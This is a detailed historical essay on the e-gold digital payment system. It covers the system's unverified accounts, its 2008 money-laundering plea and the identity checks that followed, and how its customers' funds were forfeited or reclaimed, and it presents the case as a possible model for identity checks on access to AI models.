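# The e-gold settlement as a template for identity checks on access to AI models

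## What e-gold was and why its accounts had no verified owners (1996 to 2006)

e-gold was an online payment system whose users paid one another in grams of gold. Douglas Jackson, a cancer doctor in Melbourne, Florida, put it online in 1996, shortly before PayPal and more than a decade before bitcoin. Anyone with an email address could open an account, under any name. In 2008 its operators pleaded guilty in a US court, and the settlement obliged them to find out who their customers were. Users who did not prove their identity, or who lived in countries that the company treated as high-risk, then lost most or all use of their accounts.

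In 2025 and 2026, several AI companies began asking some users for proof of identity. e-gold had earlier gone through a similar change. It began with open sign-up, kept thorough records, and later had to tie what an account could do to what the company knew about its holder. Can the conditions put on e-gold guide identity checks on access to AI models?

Most of the vocabulary comes from banking. A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a provider's duty or practice of finding out who its customer is, before or while serving them. The customer identification program is the part of KYC that collects and verifies a name, address, date of birth and official identity number. In due diligence, the provider also works out what the customer will probably use the account for and how risky that is. Riskier customers get enhanced due diligence, which means closer checks. A money transmitter is a business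 that moves funds for the public. In the United States it must register with the Treasury, hold a licence in most states, and send the authorities a suspicious activity report when a transaction above a set size looks unlawful.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. With API access, a customer's software sends requests to the provider's computers, and the provider bills an account. An open-weight model requires no account with the developer, because anyone with suitable hardware can download its trained parameters and run it. e-gold was closer to API access, since every payment passed through one company's database.

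### One payment, step by step

Two companies ran the system. e-gold Ltd, registered on the Caribbean island of Nevis, issued the currency and owed its users the gold. Gold & Silver Reserve, in Melbourne, operated the computers and also bought and sold e-gold under the name OmniPay. A new account was empty until its holder received e-gold from somebody who already had some. Most users therefore needed an exchanger, a business that converted national currency into e-gold and back. OmniPay was one of dozens of exchangers.

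The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. E-Gold, Ltd* (2007), describes one complete payment. On 15 November 2002 a customer wired $1,500 from an account at Riggs National Bank to OmniPay. Three days later OmniPay credited the customer's e-gold account with $1,432.87 worth of e-gold, so the exchange cost about 4.5 per cent. The next day $1,420 worth was transferred to a second e-gold account. A week after that, $6,000 worth was transferred from the second account to another exchanger, the London Gold Exchange, which was to pay the account holder in national currency.

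A transfer between two e-gold accounts was cheap, immediate and final. The company changed two entries in its database without moving any metal. Jackson charged 1 per cent at first and later a sliding fee capped at about $2, according to *The Alt-Currency Martyr*, a profile of him in Reason magazine.

Jackson told Congress in September 2006 that his company's sign-up form asked for a name, postal address, telephone number and email address, but that his staff verified only the email address (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Deleting Commercial Pornography Sites from the Internet*, 2006). Thousands of people entered obvious nonsense, and prosecutors found accounts in the names of Mickey Mouse, Donald Duck and "bud weiser".

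e-gold had little commercial reason to verify its customers. Banks and card companies check theirs partly because they can lose money on a bad one. e-gold made no loans and reversed no payments, so a customer who vanished left no debt behind. When the subcommittee's chairman asked Jackson whether he ran credit checks on the merchants listed on the e-gold website, Jackson said he didn't need to, because the system was immune to its users' credit risk. The law might have given e-gold a reason to check, but Jackson held that it transferred ownership of a metal, not money, and so fell outside the rules for money transmitters.

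### Pseudonymous, not anonymous

Jackson objected to the word "anonymous", and "pseudonymous" is more accurate, because each e-gold account had a lasting record of activity but no verified link to a real person. The e-gold database held every transfer since 1996, with its time and the internet address of the user's computer. Jackson told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that an account opened under a false name would stay empty until another user paid into it, and that payment would link it to an account with its own history. Tracing the chain of payments would lead to an exchanger or a customer who had given a real name. His investigators could also use shared internet addresses and similar traces to group accounts that one person controlled. He claimed that they ran more than 75 investigations a year and had never failed to identify a suspect.

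That last claim is hard to accept as it stands. At the same hearing, Jackson described the surviving sellers of child pornography as world-class experts in concealment, and he could offer only the country they worked from. The buyers were amateurs, and he said he could supply some 3,000 confirmed identities in the United States alone. So the ledger worked well for identifying people who took no precautions. A 2008 US Department of Justice assessment of digital currencies listed several ways careful users could avoid identification: hiding their internet address behind a proxy server, using public terminals, paying cash straight into an exchanger's bank account, and opening a new digital currency account after every transaction.

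Much depended on whether the exchanger at the end of the chain knew its own customer, and exchangers' practices varied enormously. By 2006 OmniPay confirmed each customer's postal address, accepted only bank wires when it sold e-gold, matched the sender's name to the order and checked customers against US sanctions lists. It required notarised proof of residence and a copy of a government photo ID from any party dealing in more than $100,000 a day. This is a simple form of tiered limits. Such limits restrict what or how much an account may do, and they rise with its verification level, meaning how far the provider has confirmed the customer's identity.

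Other exchangers accepted cash and money orders, and many worked from home with a website and a post office box. GoldAge, which two men ran from apartments in Brooklyn, sent at least $30 million to digital currency accounts from 2002 on and asked its customers for little documentation, according to the US Department of Justice. Omar Dhanani, a member of the stolen-identity forum Shadowcrew, anonymously changed other members' cash into digital gold. Jackson argued that exchangers had every reason to identify their customers, since a customer could pay by a conventional method and then reverse the payment. That risk exists with cards and cheques, but not with cash. Prosecutors alleged that e-gold never asked exchangers to register with the authorities or to identify anyone, although it listed some on its website and gave some of them wholesale rates.

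### How many people used it, and for what

The company published real-time statistics on its website, which showed 2,500,942 accounts on 25 November 2005. In the previous 24 hours, 33,179 users had logged in, and the system had processed 38,843 payments, deposits and withdrawals worth about $6.4 million, or roughly $164 each. In September 2006 Jackson told Congress that e-gold had over 3 million accounts in more than 165 countries and handled 50,000 to 70,000 transfers a day, worth more than $2 billion a year. In a 2020 essay he put the 2006 total at $3 billion. The accounts were backed by nearly 3.6 million grams of gold, worth $68 million. At $2 billion a year, each gram changed hands an average of about thirty times a year, which suggests that people used e-gold mostly for payments rather than savings.

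The number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of customers, because one person could open as many as they liked. The profile in Reason puts the number of customers at just over half a million, or about one for every six of the 3 million accounts. The average account held about $23 in gold, and many must have been empty or abandoned. This matters for any per-account limit, because a provider cannot tell from the number of accounts how many people it is dealing with.

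Jackson first advertised to libertarians who distrusted government money. Many of the people who came were from poorer countries and had more practical needs. They wanted to send money to family in India, shop online from the Arab world without a credit card, or sell goods without the risk that a buyer would later reverse the payment. In his testimony, Jackson emphasized migrant workers, and merchants whose customers had neither a card nor a bank account. A customer identification program requires documents that some of these people will struggle to produce.

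Fraudsters liked e-gold for some of the same reasons. The US Department of Justice named three groups in the indictment: operators of "high-yield investment programs", most of them Ponzi schemes that paid old investors with new investors' money; "carders", who traded stolen card numbers and identities; and sellers of child pornography. Thousands of accounts had "hyip", the usual abbreviation for these programs, in the holder's name, the email address or a payment memo. About $145.5 million passed into and out of the accounts that prosecutors listed under investment fraud, compared with about $475,000 for the listed sellers of child pornography and about $235,000 for two accounts of a single card thief. Prosecutors picked these accounts as examples, so the sums don't show how much of e-gold's business was criminal.

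### How e-gold policed itself

The first scams appeared on e-gold in October 1999, according to Ian Grigg, then an adviser to the company, in a post on his blog Financial Cryptography, *e-gold under attack* (2006). Grigg had urged e-gold to shut the schemes down because he thought they would lead the authorities to act against the whole system. The company closed the first couple and reversed the payments, but this was so expensive for honest users that Grigg decided his advice had been wrong. e-gold then began to treat complaints as disputes between customers and to wait for a court order before acting. Grigg thought this was a clever solution, but noted that the company reputedly did nothing to help small victims get a court order.

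A later idea comes close to what the court settlement required. In October 2001 the programmer Hal Finney (2001), in a mailing-list message titled *Re: Paypal problems?*, quoted a clause from the e-gold user agreement that let the company cap an account's balance according to how well the holder had identified themselves. The company had discussed possible levels on its own list. A new account would have a low cap, which would rise when the holder verified an email address and again after contact by telephone or post. A notarised statement of identity would bring the maximum. Finney did not know whether e-gold had put these levels into use.

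Prosecutors found that when staff concluded an account was being used for crime, they often set a "value limit" on what it could receive. The limit was sometimes $5,000, sometimes $500, and sometimes zero, but the holder could still spend or cash out the existing balance. The limit applied only to that account, and opening another was free. Prosecutors alleged that staff sometimes told restricted customers they could open a new account instead of sending in more documents.

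Jackson gave Congress a more favourable description. He said that blocked users could still spend, but that since 2005 other users had been able to refuse their payments, and that his staff froze accounts outright in suspected child pornography cases. He also said that staff queried the database daily for new accounts with false contact details and blocked suspicious ones, and that investigation had become the company's largest expense. The prosecutors described a single employee with no relevant experience monitoring hundreds of thousands of accounts. Both descriptions could be true, because the charges cover the years up to December 2005 and Jackson spoke nine months later.

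In 2005 e-gold joined a coalition of payment companies organised by the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and Jackson reported a 98 per cent fall in child pornography payments over the following year. The figure is his own, but Ernie Allen, the head of the center, told the same hearing that Jackson had been very aggressive in rooting out the trade. On 19 December 2005, Secret Service and FBI agents searched the Melbourne office and Jackson's home. They copied every transaction since 1996, kept the system offline for 36 hours and froze the company's bank accounts. In January 2006 a judge released the accounts but let the government keep the money it had already seized, as Grigg reported in Financial Cryptography's *G&SR / e-gold case in Washington DC court* (2006).

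By then the dispute had narrowed to whether the business needed a licence. The company had asked the government to classify e-gold as a currency so that it could register as a currency exchange, but two days before the judge's order the Treasury restated its view that e-gold was not a currency. The prosecutors relied on a federal statute that covers transferring funds for the public "by any and all means". So for its first ten years e-gold operated with no regulator requiring it to verify its account holders, and Jackson could say, with some justification, that the rules were unclear.

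In one month in late 2006, he blocked about 2,000 accounts and voluntarily gave federal investigators detailed transaction histories, according to GigaLaw's *E-gold Operator Identifies People Who Misuse System*, a summary of a Wired News report. When he pursued people who traded stolen card data, he also blocked the accounts to which they had sent e-gold, according to Reason's *Testing Medal*. Kevin Bankston, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that handing over the records broke e-gold's own privacy policy. Open sign-up gave users little privacy, because one man held a complete database and could decide when to share it.

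Opinions of e-gold still differ. The economist Kevin Dowd told Reason that Jackson was bringing in "a steady stream of crooks" and belonged on the federal payroll. Alice Fisher, who headed the Criminal Division of the US Department of Justice, called e-gold a preferred means of payment for child pornographers, identity thieves and scammers who wanted to launder money anonymously. These views are partly compatible, because investigators could use e-gold's records to trace careless criminals after a payment, but careful ones could sign up again immediately. Asked at the 2006 hearing about one particular child pornography site that took e-gold, Jackson told a congressman that e-gold shut it down "about twice a day".

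## The 2008 plea agreement and the checks e-gold introduced

Seven months after that hearing, on 24 April 2007, a federal grand jury in Washington, D.C., indicted e-gold Ltd, Gold & Silver Reserve and three of their owners: Douglas Jackson, his brother Reid, and Barry Downey, a lawyer who had co-founded the business. The Department of Justice announced the charges three days later in *Digital Currency Business E-Gold Indicted for Money Laundering and Illegal Money Transmitting* (2007). Prosecutors accused all five defendants of conspiring to launder money between 1999 and December 2005, and of running an unlicensed money transmitting business from October 2001. They also charged the three men with transmitting money in the District of Columbia without a licence there. The department listed only seven transfers between OmniPay and banks in the District, worth $6,265 in total.

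To prove laundering, prosecutors had to show that the operators knew some of the money came from crime, and they relied on e-gold's own records. Staff had labelled accounts in the database "child porn", "Scammer" or "CC fraud" but let them keep operating. Staff's value limits on suspect accounts also became evidence. Most of the transfers listed under the laundering count involved accounts that staff had limited, including one from which $725,000 moved in four transfers on 21 November 2005. The limits barely hindered users, and they gave prosecutors a record of what staff suspected.

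Jackson denied the charges. His company blamed them on a Secret Service "vendetta", according to Dark Reading's *E-Gold Indicted for Money-Laundering*, and he claimed that no other online payment system was as effective as e-gold at detecting payments for child pornography.

### Was moving gold the same as transmitting money?

Jackson had always said that e-gold transferred ownership of a metal. In court, his lawyers first tried a narrower argument, about cash.

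Section 1960 of the federal criminal code makes it a felony to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. A business counts as unlicensed if it lacks a state licence it needs, has failed to register with the Treasury, or moves funds it knows come from crime or will support it. The defence pointed out that section 1960 does not define "money transmitting business". Another federal statute, section 5330, does, and its definition covers only businesses that must report certain cash transactions. e-gold and OmniPay took no cash and had nothing to report, so their lawyers argued that the companies were not money transmitting businesses and could not have violated section 1960.

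Judge Rosemary Collyer rejected this argument on 8 May 2008 and let the US Department of Justice's case go ahead. Section 1960 separately defines "money transmitting" as transferring funds for the public "by any and all means". Congress wrote the section 5330 definition only "for the purposes of" that section. If it also governed section 1960, the broader definition in section 1960 would be pointless.

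She added that the defence had also misread section 5330. The duty to report cash applies to every money transmitter, but it requires a report only when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. A business that never takes cash is still subject to the duty, even though it never has to file a report.

The defence also argued that the law was too vague to enforce, that the court should resolve any ambiguity in the defendants' favour, and that no court had applied section 1960 to a business that didn't deal in cash. Collyer found no ambiguity and considered the defence's reading the novel one. Jackson also could not escape conviction by showing that he had sincerely believed he needed no licence. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 had removed the need to prove that an operator without a state licence knew he needed one, and Collyer applied the same reasoning to federal registration.

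The opinion did not fully settle whether gold counts as "funds". For this motion, both sides assumed that the companies were transmitting money, and Collyer had to treat the facts in the indictment as true. She came closest to addressing the question when she wrote that a money transmitting service can also move the value of a currency "through some other medium of exchange". That describes e-gold, whose users paid in dollars and usually withdrew national currency. Reason later summarised her ruling as bringing the gold value in customers' accounts within the meaning of "funds". Her reasoning leads there, but the case never went to trial, where the government would still have had to prove that the companies transmitted money.

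Jackson's view had some support. Stephen Middlebrook, then a senior Treasury lawyer, co-wrote a 2007 paper which found that four federal statutes defined "money transmitter" differently. In 2006 a lawyer for Florida's financial regulator had drafted an opinion that e-gold fell outside the state's rules. Jackson learned of the draft years later and told Reason that he would not have pleaded guilty if he had known about it. In July 2020 the companies and their former directors asked the court to vacate the convictions, as e-gold (2020) announced on its blog.

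The Florida draft is weaker evidence than Jackson suggests. It would have undercut the claim that e-gold needed a licence in Florida. But prosecutors also relied on e-gold's lack of federal registration and on the District of Columbia's licensing law, and the laundering charge did not depend on a licence.

### The plea, term by term

All five defendants pleaded guilty on 21 July 2008, about ten weeks after the ruling. The two companies admitted conspiring to launder money and conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Douglas Jackson admitted conspiring to launder money and operating the unlicensed business. Downey and Reid Jackson admitted felonies under the District of Columbia's licensing law. The Department of Justice's *Digital Currency Business E-Gold Pleads Guilty to Money Laundering* (2008) sets out the terms.

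The plea agreement required the companies to register with the Treasury as money services businesses and comply with federal and state law on money transmission. E-gold had applied to register by the time of the plea, and by November it had asked every state whether it needed a licence there. The guilty pleas made these requirements very hard to meet, because states are reluctant to license felons.

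**Verified customer identification.** The important word is "verified", since e-gold had never checked the names and addresses on its sign-up form.

Under the 2008 plea agreement, e-gold had to file suspicious activity reports with the government. Before then, its staff had decided for themselves how to handle a suspicion, and might label the account, limit it, or pass its history to investigators. Prosecutors alleged that some customers who reported investment scams received a message advising them to "educate" themselves about fraud.

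**Supervision by the tax authority.** The Bank Secrecy Act is the main US law against money laundering. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) administers it and had delegated supervision of businesses like e-gold to a division of the Internal Revenue Service. That division would supervise e-gold regularly, so there would be more than Jackson's assurance that the company was carrying out its checks.

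The companies had to hire a consultant to make sure they complied with the law. In September 2008 they hired the accounting firm KPMG to help develop their anti-money-laundering program.

The plea agreement required an auditor to verify that gold bullion fully backed all transactions. This term protected customers from the company and had nothing to do with identity.

The law already required most of what was in the plea agreement. Since July 2002, every money transmitter in the United States had needed a written anti-money-laundering program with internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits, in addition to the duty to report suspicious transactions. The plea added the consultant and the gold audit, but it mostly made e-gold do what prosecutors said it should have been doing for years.

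The department's announcement mentions no transaction limits, cap for unverified users, list of high-risk countries or rule on how many accounts one person may hold. The announcement is a summary, and the signed agreement may be more specific. But on the published terms, the court case gave e-gold a general duty to know its customers without specifying how it should treat users it had not identified.

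### The sentences and the money

Collyer sentenced the defendants on 20 November 2008, and none of them went to prison. Douglas Jackson had faced up to 20 years for the laundering conspiracy and another five for the unlicensed business. Collyer gave him three years of supervision, including six months at home with an electronic monitor, along with 300 hours of community service and a $200 fine. Reid Jackson and Downey each received three years of probation, 300 hours of community service and a $2,500 fine (Condon, 2008, *Judge spares E-Gold directors jail time*, CNET News).

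The prosecutors had argued for a harsher view. According to Laurel Rimon of the US Department of Justice, an analysis of the 65 most valuable e-gold accounts in January 2008 had linked more than 70 per cent of them to crime. This is better evidence than the accounts in the indictment, because the analysts chose these accounts by size and not because they were suspicious, but it leaves out the millions of small accounts. Rimon also questioned how much e-gold's records had helped investigators. She said that most of the internet addresses lacked good identifying information, and that many led at best to a post office box in Estonia. Her account is hard to reconcile with Jackson's claim that his investigators had never failed to identify a suspect.

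Collyer was lenient because she believed the men had not intended to break the law. Their lawyers said bad legal advice had convinced them they needed no licence. So Jackson's sincerity helped keep him out of prison, though it could not have saved him from conviction. According to Reason magazine, Collyer also saw "no reason to shut down e-gold" and every reason to bring it into compliance.

Accounts of the case give different sums, partly because they count different things. In July 2008 the two companies agreed to forfeit $1.75 million. Forfeiture takes property connected with a crime, and prosecutors had sought in the indictment all of the companies' assets, including the gold behind customers' accounts. The plea replaced that demand with a fixed debt, for which each company was liable in full. The separate fine could have reached $3.7 million, but neither company could pay that much,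 so Collyer set it at $300,000, with $10,000 due the following Monday and monthly payments from May 2009.

On those figures, the companies owed $2.05 million. Some later accounts keep the $300,000 fine but put the forfeiture at about $1.2 million. Two possible explanations, both guesses, are that the court reduced the forfeiture after the plea or that the lower figure leaves out money the government had already seized. Reason's total of more than $4 million in "fines and takings" presumably includes the earlier seizures.

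### Jackson's diagnosis

On the day of the pleas, Jackson blamed the company's failure on "design flaws in the account creation and provisioning logic" in a post on e-gold's blog, which the trade publication SC Magazine quoted. Provisioning here means deciding what a new account may do.

According to a longer extract reproduced in Financial Cryptography's *E-gold founders to plead guilty?* (2008), an e-gold account had full privileges from the moment its holder created it. It lost them only if staff suspected that the holder was hiding their identity or breaking the law. A user could also open any number of accounts, with no requirement to link them. Investigators would block one account and later discover that the same culprit had opened others.

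Ian Grigg, who wrote the Financial Cryptography post, had fallen out with e-gold's founders and won a ruling against them, so he was not a neutral observer. He assumed that prosecutors had approved Jackson's text, and he called the phrase "systemic flaw" a politeness that suited both sides. He was probably right about the phrase, because "flaw" suggests an oversight, and e-gold's managers knew about the weakness and tolerated it. The user agreement had allowed caps tied to identification since at least 2001, and staff had allegedly pointed some restricted customers towards a new account. Still, Jackson's description of how the system failed is credible because it closely matches what prosecutors had alleged a year earlier.

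Jackson's remedy was a rule of "one-human being/one e-gold User". Suppose that staff suspect a man of selling stolen card numbers and cap his account at $500. Under the old design, he can open ten more uncapped accounts. Even if staff find them all and cap each at $500, he can still receive $5,000 through them and open an eleventh for free. Under the new rule, a single $500 cap covers all his accounts together, and if e-gold bans him, he needs somebody else's identity to come back. Jackson expected this to give the company "an ever-stronger ability to blacklist a person".

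The rule doesn't necessarily limit each user to one account. SC Magazine interpreted it that way, but Jackson complained that nothing linked a person's accounts together. If e-gold knew which accounts belonged to the same person, it could add up their payments and apply one limit to the total.

The rule only works if the company can tell two people from one person with two email addresses, which requires verified identities. Verification also reversed the burden of proof. Users had to prove who they were before they could use the system fully, whereas e-gold previously had to find a reason to restrict an account.

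The identity checks burdened honest users. Jackson predicted that a regulated e-gold would be more attractive to mainstream businesses without being "less accessible to those disregarded by legacy payment systems". The Register (2008) scoffed at the idea that it would attract mainstream businesses, because legitimate businesses tend to avoid admitted felons. Jackson's claim about access is also doubtful, since some of the people he described would lack the documents needed to prove their identity.

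### The checks of October 2008

e-gold's first step was simply to stop opening accounts. In July 2008 it suspended new sign-ups until it found an "interim means" of verifying customers, according to the blog Fraud War. Sign-ups were still suspended in mid-November. This kept out newcomers and stopped blocked users from returning under new names, but it did nothing about the millions of accounts that already existed.

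e-gold also planned to rewrite its user agreement. Users would have to confirm that they would not use e-gold to break any law that applied to them, and the company could freeze the accounts of anyone its investigators caught laundering money. The old agreement had not prohibited criminal use at all, which prosecutors called unusual among internet payment systems.

In October the company required every existing user to provide a name, an address, a date of birth and an official identifying number, such as a tax number. HYIP Investors' *E-Gold Update* (2008), a post on a blog about high-yield investment programs, reproduced the company's notice. Users also had to upload images of a government photo ID, so an account in a made-up name could not pass, and of a second document, such as a utility bill, showing the address they had already given to e-gold. The company could also check users' details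 by "non-documentary" means, which usually involves comparing them with outside records. It asked customers to be patient while staff worked through an "avalanche of data".

Condon noted that GoldMoney, an overseas rival that also dealt in digital gold, already asked its customers for proof of identity.

An uploaded image is weak proof of identity, however. The US Department of Justice's 2008 assessment of digital currencies warned that customers could easily alter or falsify documents they faxed or scanned. This was a particular problem for e-gold because the carding websites where members paid one another in e-gold also sold false identity documents. The new checks made a second identity expensive and risky for most people to obtain, but carders could buy one from people they already traded with.

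The plea agreement required e-gold to verify its customers' identities. The published terms did not specify which documents to request, require e-gold to close sign-ups or impose the one-user rule. The company made those decisions itself in carrying out a general duty. It also seems to have chosen the restrictions on existing users, who could make few or no payments until they passed the checks. These were in effect tiered limits, with the highest limits for verified users and limits at or near zero for unverified users.

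e-gold's notice gave two reasons for further interruptions in some countries. In some, the company still had to sort out its licences, so it had little legal choice. In others, it judged the risk of online crime to be higher, and users would have to wait until it had procedures for due diligence and enhanced due diligence. The notice presented these interruptions as temporary, but Reason reports that Jackson locked some countries out entirely. Accounts in the countries e-gold judged risky were high-risk accounts, which the company restricted whatever the holder's own record, so a holder could send in a genuine passport and a utility bill and still be unable to pay anyone.

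## What happened to e-gold and its customers once identity was required (2009 to 2015)

e-gold stopped operating in 2009, the year after Judge Collyer had written that she saw no reason to shut it down. The defendants had promised in 2008 that both companies would comply fully with federal and state law, as the U.S. Secret Service (2008) announced, and that meant holding state licences to transmit money. But Douglas Jackson's felony convictions gave him about the worst record an applicant for such a licence could have. So the plea required the licences and also put them out of reach, which Reason calls a Catch-22. "We weren't shut down, though we did eventually have to close down," Jackson told the magazine.

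E-gold's closure is poor evidence that identity checks drive customers away. The company began restricting accounts in October 2008, the same month it introduced the checks, so it never ran a normal business with verified customers. A company with the same checks and a clean record might have survived.

Without licences, e-gold also could not pay customers what it owed them unless the authorities gave permission. Paying them would have meant converting their gold into dollars and sending the dollars on, which was the business its operators had just admitted running illegally.

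### The Value Access Plan

In 2009 e-gold offered to help the government recover the proceeds of its customers' crimes if it could repay its other customers. By November it was negotiating with Florida's financial regulator and planned to approach the authorities in other places where its customers lived, according to Ecommerce Journal's *e-gold Closer to Unblocking Frozen Accounts* (2009). On 31 December 2010 it announced an agreement with the government, which it called the Value Access Plan. The blog post *e-gold Value Access Plan* (2012) reproduces the company's description of the terms.

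On 3 June 2011, prosecutors in Maryland filed for civil forfeiture of the value in every e-gold account. Civil forfeiture is a lawsuit against property rather than a person. Judge Ellen Hollander issued a warrant on 20 June. Gold & Silver Reserve recorded each account's final balance, set it to zero and began selling the metal. By March 2012 it had sold 56,635 ounces of gold for $89.7 million, along with silver and palladium worth another $2.6 million.

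The gold sold for about $1,583 an ounce, compared with roughly $590 on the company's 2006 figures. Jackson told Reason that customers who recovered their money received 200 to 500 per cent more dollars than they had put in. That gain is plausible for people who bought before 2006, when gold was even cheaper.

To claim, a holder had to pass the identity checks on e-gold's website, file within 120 days of the launch, and let e-gold send their details to a court-appointed administrator. Each month e-gold would send a list of verified claimants to the administrator and the government. They then had ten business days to disqualify anyone, but only for known criminal activity, activity related to terrorism, or living in a country other than Iran where US sanctions barred payment. Claimants had 15 days to object. The court would then release 85 per cent of each approved claim, and the rest once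 it had settled other people's objections.

Under these terms, a person's country could still disqualify their claim, whatever their own record, as it had disqualified high-risk accounts in 2008. In October 2008, users had shown documents to a private company to keep making payments. Now they also had to pass a government review, and they could lose their own property if they failed.

Prosecutors dealt with the accounts linked to crime first, which took until December 2012. Claims for everyone else opened on 3 June 2013, four years and eight months after e-gold restricted the accounts. E-gold's official blog shows the deadline moving from 1 October to 1 November, then to 22 November and finally to 27 December. The company posted the last extension on 19 December, nearly four weeks after the previous deadline, so anyone who learned of it there had eight days left. The website closed in January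 2015.

### Where the $86.3 million went

e-gold and the Secret Service identified 12,869 accounts that contained money from crimes such as child pornography, card fraud, identity theft and investment fraud. Prosecutors wrote to the registered holders, and only 22 contested the forfeiture. The government did not oppose those 22 claims. Hollander ordered the return of $12,287 to the claimants, about $560 each, and the forfeiture of more than $10.8 million, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland, announced in *More than $10.8 Million in E-Gold, Ltd Accounts Traceable to Criminal Offenses* (2012).

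That averages about $840 an account, which doesn't fit the published plan. The plan counted an account as criminal only if it held at least an ounce of gold, which was worth nearly twice that. Presumably the company and the Secret Service ended up including smaller accounts.

The accounts linked to crime held about an eighth of the money the government had seized. That share does not measure how much of e-gold's business was criminal, because criminals had had years to withdraw their money, and e-gold had let even the holders of accounts it limited spend or cash out their balances. Investigators could also list only the accounts they had connected with an offence.

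After the claims period, Hollander ordered the forfeiture of whatever remained. *Over $56.6 Million Forfeited In E-Gold Accounts Involved In Criminal Offenses*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, gives a final total of more than $56.6 million, which includes the $10.8 million from 2012.

| Part of the money | Amount | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts linked to crime | over $10.8 million | Forfeited in 2012 |
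| Claimed by verified holders | $20.2 million | Returned |
| Unclaimed | $45.8 million | Forfeited after the claims period |
| Unexplained difference | about $9.4 million | Not stated |
| Total seized | over $86.3 million | |

Customers could claim $75.5 million once the accounts linked to crime were excluded. They recovered $20.2 million, or about 27 per cent. Leaving the unexplained $9.4 million out of the total raises that share to about 31 per cent. Some of the $9.4 million might have gone to administrative costs, but that is a guess. Even if customers had received all of it, about 60 per cent of the $75.5 million would still have gone unclaimed.

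The $86.3 million is also about $6 million less than Gold & Silver Reserve reported receiving from selling the metal. The plan allowed "reasonable exchange fees", which may explain part of the difference.

### Why most of the money went unclaimed

The government did not have to show that the customers who left $45.8 million unclaimed had done anything wrong. It argued that all the money in the system was property involved in e-gold's own crimes, and it agreed to exempt whatever verified holders claimed. The accounts that investigators had linked to crime were no longer in the pool. The title of the prosecutors' announcement describes the whole $56.6 million as being in accounts "involved in criminal offenses", but for the unclaimed money those offences were the company's. The forfeiture is therefore not evidence that roughly 70 per cent of e-gold's money belonged to people with something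 to hide.

Some of the owners had probably forgotten about their accounts. The company sold about 1.8 million grams of gold, half of what had backed the accounts in 2006. Customers had nearly three years to withdraw their money between the raid of December 2005 and the restrictions of October 2008, and the most attentive had good reason to do so, so those who remained probably included many who had stopped paying attention.

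Many balances were also too small for customers to bother claiming. In 2006 the average account held about $23 in gold, which would have been worth about $62 at the price the company got. Few people would send identity documents to a convicted company, and have the government review their name, for that amount. Even at $62 each, though, 740,000 accounts would hold the entire $45.8 million. Prosecutors did not publish the number of claimants or the sizes of the unclaimed balances, so how much small accounts contributed is unknown.

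Others were willing to identify themselves but couldn't get into their accounts. In May 2013 a reader commented on Financial Cryptography's *US moves to freeze Gold payment reserves* (2007) that he had received a paper letter inviting him to log on and confirm his identity. He had just thrown out the files containing his account number and password, and assumed he would miss out. This is one anecdote, but he doesn't seem to have been hiding, since he had evidently given e-gold a working postal address and was happy to discuss his account in public.

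Holders who had signed up under a false name faced a different problem. The plan paid people who could prove that an account was theirs, and someone who had registered as Mickey Mouse would have struggled to do that with a passport. A passport can show who a person is, but not that they opened a particular account ten years earlier. Adding identity checks to existing pseudonymous accounts generally raises this difficulty.

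People who held e-gold through an intermediary may have had no account to claim on. 1mdc, a payment system built on top of e-gold, kept its reserves in e-gold accounts and ran its own ledger for its users. In April 2007 it announced that a US court order had closed all its e-gold accounts. Its users could still pay one another but could no longer access the e-gold backing their balances. It is unclear whether any of 1mdc's reserves remained in the pool that the government seized in 2011. If they did, e-gold's records would have listed 1mdc as the holder, not the people who had paid for the gold.

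Fear of identification probably did keep some people from trying to recover their money. The best evidence is that holders of the accounts linked to crime recovered about 0.1% of the money in them, while other customers recovered more than a quarter of theirs. Lost passwords and years of delay affected both groups, so they can't easily explain such a large gap. The comparison is rough, though, because holders of the accounts linked to crime had to contest a forfeiture in court and could have had as little as 35 days to do it, while other customers eventually had almost seven months to file a claim.

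That comparison also calls for caution because some of the prosecutors' letters went to the wrong people. Some recipients replied that they were victims of identity theft and had no connection with e-gold. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland did not say how many, but it reported that the true owners of those accounts were still unknown.

These replies matter more for the design of identity checks than the 27 per cent does. An invented name such as Mickey Mouse is easy to spot, but a stolen name looks like an honest customer's. Comparing it with outside records, as e-gold proposed to do in 2008, could make things worse, because the records would confirm that the person exists and lives at the stated address. To catch the fraud, a provider has to check that the person opening the account is the person named. Even with e-gold's complete ledger and the Secret Service's help,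 the investigation of some accounts led only to an innocent person whose name had been stolen.

### Jackson's attempt to overturn the convictions

Jackson still maintains that the prosecution was wrong, and he has some support from the judge who signed the first search warrants. Thirteen days after the December 2005 raid, Judge John Facciola complained that he had been led to believe he was helping to break up a child pornography ring. He said it had never occurred to him "in my wildest dreams" that the company had been negotiating with the Internal Revenue Service over whether the Bank Secrecy Act applied to it.

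In their 2020 petition, the companies and their former directors asked for a writ of coram nobis, which a court uses to correct a fundamental error in its own earlier judgment. They argued that the government had concealed Florida's 2006 draft opinion so that it "could make an example" of e-gold, according to *E-Gold Claims US Officials Buried Key Report in 2008 Landmark Crypto Ruling* (2020). The draft contradicted the indictment's allegation that the companies needed a Florida licence.

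The argument is based on the Brady rule, which requires prosecutors to give the defence evidence that could help it. Jackson found the draft through a public records request, and he also discovered that the Secret Service had told Florida's regulator not to communicate with him or his associates. He says that if he had seen the draft in time, he would have asked the District of Columbia's regulator for a similar opinion.

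Jackson needs to show only that the draft would have changed his decision to plead, which is easier than showing that the Florida lawyer was right about the law, though the laundering charge would have remained. The draft's standing is also uncertain. By November 2009 the same Florida office was setting requirements for the Value Access Plan, so it evidently treated e-gold as within its jurisdiction, at least after the guilty pleas.

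A ruling in another case casts doubt on how much a letter from the District's regulator would have helped. Larry Harmon ran Helix, a service that disguised where bitcoin had come from, and prosecutors charged him under the same federal statute and the same District licensing law. The e-gold petition included as an exhibit a 2016 letter in which the District's regulator told a company, COEPTIS, that it could issue a private currency without a licence. The government disclosed the letter in Harmon's case, and he cited it in asking the court to reconsider whether the District law covered bitcoin.

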